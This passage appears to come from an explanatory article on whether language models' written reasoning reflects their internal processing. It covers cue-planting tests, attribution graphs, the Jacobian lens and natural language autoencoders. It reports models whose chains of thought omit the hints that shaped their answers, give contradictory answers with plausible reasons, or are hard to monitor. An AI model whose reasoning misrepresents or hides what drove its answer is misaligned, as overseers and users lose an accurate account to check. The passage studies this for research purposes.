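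Two more tests support this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. With the square root, a wrong suggestion made Haiku waver, but it still ended with the right answer.

The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint at all, because that again depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also knew roughly what they were looking for, which makes a mismatch easier to find than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

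Most tests of written reasoning do not look inside the model. In a common one, researchers plant a cue, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue when it affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (March 2026) describes another test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on those steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes looking for contradictions. For instance, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and give plausible reasons each time.

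Newer models do better on such tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found that they were generally more faithful, though still not entirely so.

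Even reasoning that mentions the hint may leave out other influences that nobody planted. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models can appear faithful and yet be hard to monitor because their reasoning omits key factors, and that this varies sharply between families of models. A user can therefore learn some of the steps towards an answer by reading a chain of thought, but if it omits a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

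In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that relying on a model's written reasoning may not be acceptable in medicine, because that reasoning often misrepresents what the model does internally.

### Words the model has not written

A more recent Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), reported that a model can put only a small part of its activity into words. This suggests why a model's account of itself may be incomplete.

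They find this part with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how strongly the activity in one layer pushes the model towards saying each word, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the layer's list of numbers at one token, h_final is the last layer's list at the same token or a later one, and E is the average over tokens and 1,000 texts. If a small increase in one number raises another three times as much in one text and by the same amount in the next, the average slope is 2. Multiplying a layer's activity by J and applying the model's own final step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out activity that tends to make the model say a word in general, not just in one text.

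When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the list, although they were in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, simple recall of facts and correct grammar don't depend on this activity either.

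If this is right, a model may be unable to describe most of its own processing, even if its developers train it to answer honestly. The rough estimate and the table of last digits could be part of the processing it can't describe, which would explain why Haiku described carrying instead. But the lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. The model may therefore be able to report some concepts that the lens misses.

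Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, replace lists of words with sentences. One copy of the model receives the activity from a single layer and writes a short description of it. Another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards both copies for bringing the rebuilt activity closer to the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activity captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original.

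This produces fluent English without anyone naming features by hand, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a successful reconstruction doesn't make the description true. Suppose the first copy writes "the text is about the weather" whenever, and only when, the activity represents a sum that ends in 5. The second copy can learn to reconstruct the activity perfectly from this sentence, even though the sentence is false.

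To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the describing copy on summaries of the preceding text and then penalised it for drifting from that style. Šekrst and Geld point out that this keeps the descriptions in ordinary English but doesn't check whether they are accurate. They report that Anthropic itself reads the descriptions for general themes instead of single claims, and looks for support from other methods before fully trusting a finding.

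The best support comes from editing a description and seeing how the model's output changes. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that the second line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", turned both versions back into activity, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference between them. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

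They ran a similar test on a task in which the description said that even numbers earn a reward. Replacing "rewarded" with "penalised" changed the model's choices, which they took as evidence that the description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activity affects the choice, but not that it must be a belief. The model would respond to the edit in the same way if the activity were a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.
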